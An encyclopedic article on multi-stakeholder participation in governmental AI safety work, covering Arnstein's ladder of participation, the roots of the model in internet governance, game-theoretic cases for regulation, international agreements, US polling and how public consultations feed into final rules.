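# Multi-stakeholder participation in governmental AI safety processes

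## What multi-stakeholder participation means and who takes part

Multi-stakeholder participation in governmental AI safety processes means involving companies, researchers, civil society organisations and members of the public in efforts by governments and international organisations to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Examples include a ministry publishing a draft rule for comment, a government laboratory testing a company's unreleased model with the company's cooperation, and diplomats holding a summit that technology executives attend. What outsiders can do differs greatly between these settings.

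### The terms

AI safety means work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including misuse, malfunction and loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that governments requested at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, similarly describes a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and counts loss of control among the malfunctions. How broadly AI safety is defined affects who has an obvious claim to take part. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of capability. An artists' union, for example, has a clear stake in a discussion of copyright but would have to justify joining one about biological weapons.

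A stakeholder is any person or organisation that affects a decision or is affected by it. The Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, similarly includes everyone whom AI systems affect, directly or indirectly. "AI actors", who play an active part in a system's life cycle, are a subset. Almost everyone is a stakeholder under this definition, so whoever convenes a process has to decide who takes part. The Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021) lists the convenor's power to define the issues and choose the participants as one of the weaknesses of such initiatives.

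Civil society means organisations that are neither state bodies nor businesses, such as rights groups, unions and consumer associations. In practice, the boundaries are not always clear. Bengio and colleagues list the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation among the civil society reviewers of their report, but also NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry.

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, defines frontier models by computing power, a measure that companies can check themselves against. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more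 than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning. A company qualifies as a frontier developer once it starts such a run, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) define the frontier by capability instead of a fixed threshold for training compute, because the boundary keeps moving. A fixed threshold is easy to apply but becomes outdated. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now raise a model's capabilities by using more computing power while it produces an answer, which a training threshold misses. A capability test tracks what people worry about, but somebody has to run it and judge the result.

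### What each group brings

Governments bring legal authority. Companies, charities and elected officials can all claim to speak for people in some way, but according to the Carnegie Council essay, only states can implement and enforce an outcome.

Companies bring technical knowledge, and frontier developers know things that nobody else does, such as which data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues report that much of this stays private, sometimes for good reasons such as security or intellectual property, though secrecy can also hide bad practice. Outsiders cannot get this information by building a copy, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The leading companies also hold in-house systems that are more capable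 than anything the public can use. A government that excludes developers therefore misses much of this information, but if it relies on them alone, it sees only what they choose to share.

Independent researchers can develop test methods and check companies' claims. Qiao and colleagues make this role conditional on researchers stating the scope and uncertainty of their conclusions and any conflicts of interest. This condition matters because testers often need the developer's permission to access the model. International organisations can align terminology and standards between countries and make it easier to share incident reports across borders.

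Civil society organisations and the people whom AI systems affect bring knowledge of harms. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, argue that people affected by an algorithm hold evidence that audits and simulations cannot capture. They distinguish seven kinds of expertise, those of technical practitioners, academics, elected representatives, civil society, industry, affected communities and international partners. They call the habit of privileging technical expertise and giving everyone else a symbolic hearing "expertocracy". They also assert, without testing it, that no kind of expertise can replace another. This claim is easier to accept for harms that have already happened, such as those from a biased hiring tool, than for a catastrophe that nobody has yet experienced.

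### Who may speak, who writes, who decides

Three kinds of process are easy to confuse, and one test separates them. Ask who may speak, who writes the text and who decides.

In a multilateral process, only states decide, and their delegates normally write the text, though others may be heard. In a multi-stakeholder process, non-state participants take part alongside governments, with roles ranging from a right to comment to a share in the decision. Calling a process multi-stakeholder therefore establishes only that these participants can speak, not that they help draft or decide. In co-regulation, a more specific arrangement, the law sets a duty, outside parties help draft a text on how to meet it, and a public authority makes the final decision. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks) is an example.

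Participants can supply a good part of a law's content without having a vote on it, as a working group did with California's SB 53. According to the California State Assembly staff analysis of the bill, Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill on frontier models in 2024 and then convened the group to craft a policy framework. The group published its final report in June 2025, and legislators drafted SB 53 to carry out its recommendations.

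Governments' nominees could comment on the *International AI Safety Report* but not decide its content, which reverses the usual arrangement. More than thirty countries and international organisations nominated experts to its advisory panel. Australia's member came from CSIRO, the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also reviewed drafts, but the independent writing team had full discretion over the content. Governments may find this easier to accept because the report makes no policy recommendations.

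Convenors often leave an initiative's purpose and powers vague. According to the Carnegie Council essay, participants frequently cannot tell whether an initiative is there to consult them or can enforce anything. The essay also reports that many countries outside the usual group of participants would prefer a multilateral process, because they already know how to work in one and may see it as more legitimate. In a process open to all stakeholders, a small state can find itself sitting beside a company with a far larger policy staff.

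### Arnstein's ladder

Participation can range from a right to comment to a share in the decision, with many degrees in between. Park (2025), in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for 'More Inclusive' AI Means Getting Stakeholder Engagement Right*, argues for judging engagement by how the organiser treats people, whether power shifts and what results, rather than just by whether an organisation talked to outsiders. The best-known scale of participation comes from Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. She drew on American programmes for poor neighbourhoods, one of which she had helped to run as an adviser on participation. She defined participation as a redistribution of power that lets people excluded from politics help to decide.

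Her ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. She calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because people may hear and speak but cannot make anyone heed them. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, are degrees of real power.

One of Arnstein's own cases, the siting of six small playgrounds in Providence, Rhode Island, could be placed on most of these rungs. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, and the city proposed four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one. When black representatives objected, an official replied with a long technical account of land and costs per square foot. Most residents did not understand it and endorsed the plan, although federal observers could see that the budget allowed a fairer split. Arnstein classes this as informing because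 information went only from the city to the residents.

If the city had instead held a hearing on the sites and then decided alone, that would be consultation. Giving two residents seats on a parks committee whose other members can outvote them would be placation. In a partnership, the city and the residents choose the sites together, under rules that neither side can change alone. Residents have delegated power if they hold most of the committee's seats and real powers over the plan, and they have citizen control if a neighbourhood corporation receives the money and runs the whole project. At the other end of the scale, a hand-picked committee that approves a finished map is manipulation, and a meeting that turns into a lesson on how to control one's children is therapy.

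The number of seats participants hold does not by itself determine their rung on Arnstein's ladder. In Philadelphia, the residents' council held only five of the eleven seats on a planning committee, but Arnstein still calls the arrangement a partnership. No plan could go to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. The residents also had more than $20,000 a month for their own organisers, planners and other staff. The city agreed to these terms only after the residents threatened to mobilise a protest against its grant application.

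Arnstein called the ladder a simplification, writing that the real world might need 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. The second caveat is serious for AI because the outsiders in an AI safety process include some of the richest companies in the world, whereas hers were poor residents. An organiser could give a frontier developer a partnership and a patients' group a consultation, and still accurately call the process multi-stakeholder. Each participant's rung therefore has to be judged separately. A high rung for a company that the rules will bind may even be a sign of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve those it regulates.

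Writers on AI governance disagree about how much power the public should have. Sahoo and Chhawacharia would increase it with the level of risk, using comment periods and hearings for low risks, citizen panels for medium ones and, for high risks, a binding share in the decision that includes a veto. Qiao and colleagues assign responsibilities according to who controls the models, has the information and can respond. This gives companies the main responsibility, while the public reports problems, receives feedback and takes part in oversight, which is roughly consultation on Arnstein's scale. The case for a veto is stronger on grounds of consent, but the proposal is untested, and Sahoo and Chhawacharia concede that they have no clear method for deciding who legitimately represents a community.

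Current practice is closer to the modest version. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that more than half had relatively stable arrangements for joining international mechanisms, and nearly 40% had them for public participation. Even the lower figure may overstate public participation, because the indicator also covers media oversight, risk communication and AI literacy.

### From internet governance to AI

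The multi-stakeholder idea came into AI policy from internet governance. Engineers, companies and academics had built the internet and agreed its technical standards largely without treaties, and by the early 2000s governments wanted to settle who should be in charge. They took the question to a United Nations summit on the information society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. At Geneva they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group on internet governance. According to a background paper from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the group's tasks included working out the respective roles of governments, business and civil society. An account from the publisher Tudor Rose attributes the group's success to open consultations at every meeting and to not having to negotiate a compromise. A body that has to write rules does not have that second advantage.

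The outcome was still a compromise. The World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) repeated the Geneva principle that internet management should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", with business, civil society and international organisations taking a full part alongside states. It called for a multi-stakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels", but also declared policy authority over the internet to be the sovereign right of states. It created the Internet Governance Forum, which was open to all stakeholders but had no oversight function and no power to bind anyone. On the speak, write, decide test, everyone could speak at the Forum, but it made no binding decisions. Even so, ITU (2013) described the multi-stakeholder model as the recognised global model for internet governance.

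AI policymakers borrowed the vocabulary of multi-stakeholder participation. In May 2019 the OECD's members adopted the first AI principles that governments had signed up to, and addressed them to all stakeholders. The OECD (2024) kept its broad definition of "stakeholders" when it revised the text, and governments used the same language in the 2024 Seoul Declaration. The Carnegie Council essay argues that the model, which had often worked well for narrow technical standards, is harder to apply to AI because ethics, rights and development bring in participants with opposing political outlooks. Engineers who disagree about a protocol still all want the network to connect, whereas participants in AI safety processes may disagree about which harms matter, and some will pay for precautions that others choose.

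### The routes in

Outsiders reach government work on AI safety by six main routes. The table gives the usual pattern for each; individual processes depart from it.

| Route | Who gets in | Output | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Anyone who answers a public call; for a citizen panel, people whom the organiser selects | Comments or recommendations, often with an official summary | The ministry or agency |
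| Joint drafting | Companies, researchers and civil society groups that apply and meet the entry conditions | A code of practice | The public authority that approves the code |
| Standards committee | Experts, mostly from companies and research bodies, often through national standards organisations | A technical standard | The committee and its member bodies; a public authority may then give the standard legal effect |
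| Advisory body | People whom governments or international organisations appoint or nominate | A report or advice | The government that receives it |
| International meeting | State delegations, plus invited companies, researchers and civil society groups | A declaration, a summary or voluntary commitments by companies | States for the declaration, each company for its own promises |
| Model testing | A government AI safety institute, the developer and sometimes outside specialists | Test findings, public or confidential | Usually the developer, unless the law lets a regulator step in |

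## Why governments and international organisations are given the leading role

Supporters of government leadership on AI safety make four arguments. First, AI can harm people who neither make nor buy it. Second, competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage. Third, only a state can force a company to open its records, inspect it and fine it. Fourth, only public bodies answer to voters or member states. These arguments rest on different premises, so an objection to one does not necessarily weaken the others.

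### Harm to people outside the transaction

Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. The argument for government leadership rests on the assumptions that AI can impose such costs and that companies invest in safety mainly to avoid losses of their own. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a developer $10 million in lost sales and prevent $30 million of expected harm, of which $5 million would fall on the developer. By skipping the extra testing, the developer would come out $5 million ahead, while society as a whole would lose $20 million. This would be true even if the developer had no competitors.

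Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, which harm victims in ways the product's development budget doesn't account for. They add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 specialists, argued that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that automates the whole economy, but that nobody would be left to hold them liable if it led to human extinction.

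Liability law could in principle solve the problem without a regulator. If the developer in the example expected to pay for all $30 million of harm, it would run the test. But victims would first have to show who caused the harm, and Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. A company also cannot pay more than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats this limit as less of a problem for the biggest developers, because they control enormous assets. It gives more weight to the race for market share and to underinvestment in safety research, which is expensive to start and benefits rivals.

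The same paper finds far less evidence of distorted incentives for frequent, minor accidents. The externality argument is therefore much stronger for catastrophes than for everyday product faults, which existing liability law and dissatisfied customers may give companies enough reason to prevent.

### Competition between developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to test a new model before releasing it or release it untested. If both test, each earns 6. If only one releases untested, it reaches the market first and earns 8, and the other earns 2. If both release untested, each earns 4.

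Whatever B does, A earns more by releasing: 8 instead of 6 if B tests, and 4 instead of 2 if B releases. The same is true for B, so releasing is the dominant strategy for both. Both developers therefore release and earn 4, although each would have earned 6 if both had tested. Neither gains by switching to testing alone, because its earnings would drop from 4 to 2.

Suppose a government imposes a penalty of 3 on any untested release. Releasing alone then earns 5, less than the 6 from testing. Releasing when the rival also releases earns 1, less than the 2 from testing. Testing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers test and neither is penalised. Any penalty above 2 would work if it were certain, because a developer gains 2 by skipping the test in either case. But if the regulator detects only half of untested releases, the expected penalty is 1.5 and both developers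 still release. A penalty of 3 works only if the regulator detects more than two-thirds of them.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the penalty applies only to A, perhaps because B is in another country. A's earnings come first in each pair.

| Choices | No penalty | Penalty of 3 on both | Penalty of 3 on A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| A releases untested, B tests | 8, 2 | 5, 2 | 5, 2 |
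| A tests, B releases untested | 2, 8 | 2, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Both release untested | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 4 |
| **Result** | Both release | Both test | A tests, B releases |

Developer A tests its model because testing earns it more whatever B does: 6 rather than 5 if B tests, and 2 rather than 1 if B releases without testing. B releases without testing because that earns it 8 rather than 6 if A tests, and 4 rather than 2 if A doesn't. A therefore earns 2, half of what it earned with no rule, while B, the less careful developer, takes most of the market and an untested model still reaches the public.

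Research on technology races supports the idea that competition can favour speed over safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Armstrong and colleagues (2016) with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. It also cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed.

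The example assumes that both developers would be better off if both tested, which may not be true. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players each earn 2 per round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. They earn more overall by both developing safely only if the maximum risk they can build up through unsafe play exceeds about 13%. Below that level, companies would have no commercial reason to welcome a penalty, and it would have to be justified by harm to other people.

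Real companies can also watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximising firms would hold back without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research or institutions, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

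Suppose neither of two firms is ahead, and their profits grow by 10% a year if both race. If safety advances at half of full speed and the firms keep pace with it, their profits grow by 5%. Racing adds five percentage points of growth, so both firms do better by holding back if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 5% a year. They may still race, because each is tempted to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, both are stable, so firms can get stuck in a race that neither wants.

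This is a serious challenge to the competition argument, but the firms in the model care only about their own profits. With the numbers above, a 2% annual risk of disaster would not stop the race, though many people outside the companies would consider that risk intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This gives governments a reason to require disclosure of internal capabilities even if they regulate nothing else.

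*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models largely assume an arms race or a winner-takes-all market. Shared safety benchmarks, joint testing and agreements to share exceptional profits could make cooperation more attractive. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on whether these work in the long run.

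### The power to compel

A regulator cannot enforce a penalty for releasing untested AI systems unless it can find out which developers tested theirs. A government can order developers to hand over records, send in inspectors and punish those who refuse. Private organisations have weaker powers. An insurer can refuse cover, and a large customer can make an audit a condition of its contract, but a developer that dislikes those terms can look for another insurer or customer. It can escape the law only by leaving the country or giving up the market.

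Governments do not always use their power to impose legal obligations. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) contrasts the European Union's binding testing requirements with the United States' reliance on executive orders, voluntary disclosure and non-binding guidance. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies could have made the same promises without the government, whose distinctive role would have been to make them legally binding.

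Governments that want to compel companies need working systems for doing so, because a legal power to inspect has little deterrent effect if nobody carries out inspections. In the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed, only about a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and a little over 40% had them for independent verification.

### Answering to the public

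Tests can help estimate how dangerous a model is, but they cannot determine how much danger people should accept in return for its benefits. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions about acceptable risk before they release a model. A company answers for such decisions mainly to its owners and customers, who may be a small fraction of the people at risk. An elected government answers to voters, a much larger group who can remove it from office.

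UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the point about consent in Geneva in July 2026, when he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments and others. According to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026), he warned that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" without a plan or consent. He also said that many nations had little say in decisions that may shape their futures.

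This argument works only if the public body answers to the people at risk, and often it does not. Many governments never face a competitive election. A democratic government answers only to its own voters, and American voters cannot consent on behalf of people in Kenya. International organisations answer to member states, some of which have unelected governments. The legitimacy argument therefore gives public bodies a better claim to lead than companies in many cases, but how much better depends on the government.

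### The case for international bodies

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that give three reasons to prefer international agreements to domestic rules alone: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so verifying compliance will probably require cooperation; harms from AI cross borders; and without cooperation, competition between states could lead them to neglect safety.

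The third reason is the problem in the last column of the table, where a penalty binds only A. Suppose A and B are in different countries, and each government cares only about the earnings of its own developer. If both governments impose the penalty, each country gets 6. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 8. If neither does, each gets 4. The governments face the same choice as the developers did, and each does better by not imposing the penalty, whatever the other does.

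A government that also counts harm to its own citizens may act without waiting for others. With these numbers, it would act once it expected an untested release by its own developer to cause more than 2 units of harm at home. Harm abroad would not affect its decision, so countries that only receive the technology would remain exposed. A government with a large market can also penalise foreign companies that sell there, but this gives it little influence over a model that a foreign developer uses only internally.

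An international agreement could close these gaps, but someone would have to enforce it. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which an international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. States would have to give that network authority over their own companies, which is a much bigger step than agreeing on principles. Bengio and colleagues list other drawbacks of international coordination. It constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules and can involve long negotiations between countries with different priorities.

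Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argued in January 2026 that the United Nations must lead because a few places control AI while many more are affected by it. Citing the ITU, they report that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have no such computing hubs. They also count 118 countries that take no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance. Camelli and de Mooij expect rules written by small groups of countries to reflect those countries' power, and conclude that only the UN can bring together the states that regulate AI, the companies that build it and the groups that represent the public interest in a forum to which every state belongs.

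They concede that the OECD, the G7 and regional bodies can move faster on technical standards. More seriously, the competition argument and the legitimacy argument require different groups of countries. An agreement can stop a race only if it binds the countries where frontier developers work. Bengio and colleagues cite figures showing that the United States produced 64.5% of notable AI models in 2024 and China 24.2%, so a deal between those two governments would cover most of the field. But Camelli and de Mooij object to giving everyone else no say, as such a deal would. The UN's universal membership is a good reason to discuss shared rules there, but it does not show that the UN can enforce them, and the Global Dialogue does not negotiate binding texts.

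The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) also favours a system centred on the UN. It argues that individual countries and regions struggle to constrain risks that cross borders, and that export controls and technological blockades make cooperation harder. The organisation is based in China, a major target of such controls, but the problem is general, since the governments that would have to cooperate on safety are also trying to hold back each other's industries.

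### Objections to government leadership

Governments often lack the expertise to judge frontier AI. Of the countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed, fewer than 40% had relatively stable capacity for adversarial testing and safety audits, and only about a fifth had it for mitigating risks and controlling deployment. More than half of these countries were high-income, so the world as a whole is probably less prepared. The scores also count the work of companies and research institutions, so governments alone might score lower.

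Developers share some of this ignorance. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers cannot yet reliably explain why models produce particular outputs, and that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how models behave in the real world.

More importantly, greater knowledge does not remove a developer's incentive to take risks with other people's safety. In the two-developer example, both companies could know exactly what the tests would reveal and still release without testing, so putting the better-informed party in charge would not solve the problem. A government needs access to that party's knowledge and independent experts who can check it. The expertise objection is therefore a good reason to let companies and researchers take part, but it does not establish that companies should lead.

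Even a prominent proposal for private oversight keeps a role for the state. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a centralised government regulator would be a poor choice for practical and political reasons. It proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies, which would check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from liability when users misuse their systems. This scheme could bring in expertise faster than a ministry could hire it. But the developer most willing to cut corners could stay out, and the protection from liability would remove some of the pressure on companies to pay for harm to others.

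Participation also carries a risk of regulatory capture. For example, a regulator that gets most of its facts from the companies it supervises may come to share their view of what is reasonable. Government testing bodies partly reduce this risk by giving the state some knowledge of its own.

Governments are also slow. Bengio and colleagues write that the best models improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Co-regulation can reduce the delay, because a code is easier to revise than a law. But faster revision does not help much when evidence is missing, because governments may choose ineffective or harmful measures if they act early and may leave people unprotected if they wait. Companies face the same uncertainty, but they can change an internal policy in a week.

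Some leaders of frontier developers have called for slower development so that regulation can catch up, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Consistent with the competition argument, a company may make this request because it wants to be careful but would fall behind its competitors if it were careful alone. An established company may also want protection from newcomers, a risk that Fudenberg and Koh note critics have warned about. The request alone does not reveal which motive is at work. A rule that applies only to the largest developers is less open to the suspicion of shielding them from newcomers than one that imposes the same fixed costs on everyone.

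The objection that governments pursue national advantage is harder to answer. Fortune reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. A government that sees AI as a race between countries has the same reason to neglect safety as a company that sees it as a race between firms. An agreement between states is the usual answer to this problem, but it would need the signatures of the governments with the strongest reason to avoid one. Fudenberg and Koh offer some hope by suggesting that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the two countries could restrain themselves when both see a high risk of shared disaster and neither can hide its progress for long, though neither condition is guaranteed.

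Finally, governments may misuse AI themselves. Camelli and de Mooij report that public authorities are rapidly adopting it for welfare eligibility decisions, predictive policing and court case analysis. They cite a 2025 OECD survey of more than 200 public-sector uses, which found fragmented oversight, inconsistent accountability and few ethical or audit conditions in procurement. They find similar gaps in UN agencies. The power to compel access to the most capable models increases the risk, since a state may want to use them for surveillance or repression.

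To address state misuse, Camelli and de Mooij would set minimum standards for transparency, independent audit and human oversight in government AI systems, and would apply them to private contractors too. These standards would help where courts and legislatures can enforce them against the government, but would do little elsewhere. Giving companies the leading role would not solve the problem either, because they sell AI to governments. The danger of state misuse is better understood as a reason to divide power and to include civil society organisations that can criticise both the state and its suppliers.

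### Public opinion on the pace of AI

The legitimacy argument would be stronger if the public had asked governments to act. In the United States, polls suggest that most people want AI to develop more slowly or under firmer control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The survey was conducted on 24–28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent said that AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said too slowly. Fortune reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

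Other surveys from the same year found similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, with 19% choosing about the right pace, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* found that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast. The questions were not identical, so the small differences between the figures are weak evidence of change over time. But three pollsters found roughly the same majority, so the result is unlikely to be due to how a question was worded.

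The same polls show much less confidence in the people who would carry out a mandate to prioritise AI safety. In the Fox News poll, 63% doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Labow reports that 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said that neither could be trusted to do a good job.

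The results are not a mandate for any particular policy. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want compulsory testing, a pause or just protection for workers. About as many respondents called protecting workers a high priority as said the same of human control. Respondents rated each priority separately, so they could call both human control and economic growth very important without choosing between them. About half rated technological innovation as highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. Support for government action at home does not imply support for a treaty or a leading role for the UN. All three surveys covered only Americans, but American AI models also affect many people elsewhere.

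## Open consultations and citizen panels

In an open consultation, a government publishes a draft or a list of questions, and anyone may reply in their own words before a deadline. For a citizen panel, an organiser picks a small group of ordinary people by lot, briefs them and asks what they would recommend. In a poll, by contrast, the pollster writes both the questions and the possible answers.

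### Questions, deadlines and who replies

Whoever runs a consultation chooses its questions. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should include. The official notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), stated that the plan was meant to sustain American "AI dominance" and spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". It also listed about twenty topics, including risks and safety standards, so respondents could ask for compulsory testing, but they had to argue for it against a goal the president had already set by executive order.

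Officials can also ask too many questions. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) ran the US consultation in 2024, on models whose trained parameters anyone can download. NTIA asked nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

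The table sets these three consultations beside the Action Plan request.

| Consultation | Time open | Submissions | Largest group | What officials then published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, responsible AI, 2023 | Just over nine weeks | 510 | Individuals, 36% of published submissions | An interim response linking some measures to submissions |
| Colombia, AI roadmap, 2024 | Nine days | 73 | Academia, 57.5% | A final roadmap with no marked changes |
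| United States, open models, 2024 | About five weeks | 326 | Individuals, 74% | A report that mentioned the comments but did not trace their effect |
| United States, AI Action Plan, 2025 | Just over five weeks | 10,068 | Individuals, 93% | The responses themselves |

Colombia's consultation on its draft roadmap had little effect. The science ministry released the draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry published the final version six days after the deadline for comments. It told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content. Of the 73 respondents, only one was classed as an individual and three as civil society organisations.

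Australia made more effort, holding roundtables and an online town hall as well as taking written submissions. These events had 549 attendances in total. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the Robodebt scandal may have helped turnout, because the consultation overlapped with an official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

The share of the population that replies is a poor measure of a consultation. All three governments have been criticised because less than one per cent replied, but one per cent of Americans would be more than three million people, and a consultation can work well with a few hundred replies if they come from the right range of people. The stronger complaint is about who was missing. The Administrative Conference of the United States is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Its *Public Engagement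 in Rulemaking* (2018) warns that a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, may reach only those who were likely to take part anyway. It recommends seeking out affected people and experts who don't follow the agency's work.

### Whether officials must answer

American law treats a proposed rule differently from a request for ideas. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, consider them and explain the final rule. This procedure is called notice-and-comment rulemaking.

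The Act requires agencies to consider comments but does not explicitly require a written response. Levin (2025) explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that courts had for decades treated silence on an important comment as a sign that a rule was arbitrary. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court went further and described a procedural duty to "consider and respond to significant comments". People who challenge a rule in court can therefore argue that the agency ignored a serious objection.

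The duty applies to issues, so an agency does not have to answer each letter. Yale Journal on Regulation adds that an agency runs no legal risk by overlooking a strong argument that nobody submitted. Suppose an agency proposes compulsory tests for AI models. Five thousand people object that the deadline is too short, and one engineer shows that the test gives false results for a whole class of models. The agency has two issues to answer, and leaving the engineer's unanswered may put the rule at greater risk in court. It can reject both objections if it gives adequate reasons.

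A request for information carries no such duty. According to ACUS, agencies generally use one while deciding whether to act and what broad approach to take. If a proposed rule follows, ACUS recommends that the agency explain how the earlier comments influenced it. If no rule follows, a disappointed respondent has none to challenge. In the Action Plan notice, officials promised only to take comments "into consideration". Respondents also had to agree that the government could reuse their text "without attribution", so a company's paragraph could appear in the plan without readers knowing its source.

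Officials can still choose to explain how they used comments. The working group whose recommendations led to California's SB 53 put a draft online in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions. Academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group summarised this feedback without naming individual contributors and explained how it had used it.

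Australia's interim response likewise linked the creation of a temporary expert group to submissions asking for specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments they studied was truly responsive, which seems harsh on Australia given their own evidence.

Levin defends the duty to respond, arguing that it improves decisions and gives people reasons they can evaluate. He also discusses the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg's doubt that rulemaking can put citizens on an equal footing, since officials pay most attention to industry and other experienced participants. A duty to answer significant points helps people who can make them, which often requires a lawyer or an engineer.

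### What can be traced into a final rule

Notice-and-comment rulemaking leaves a proposal, a set of comments and a final text, so researchers can look for changes between the proposal and the final text. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gathered 42.3 million comments on US federal rules from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to match the comments' claims to individual provisions. Among comments on provisions that the agency later modified, the agency took wording directly from about 11% and adopted the substance of another 12% in its own words. For comments matched to newly added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%.

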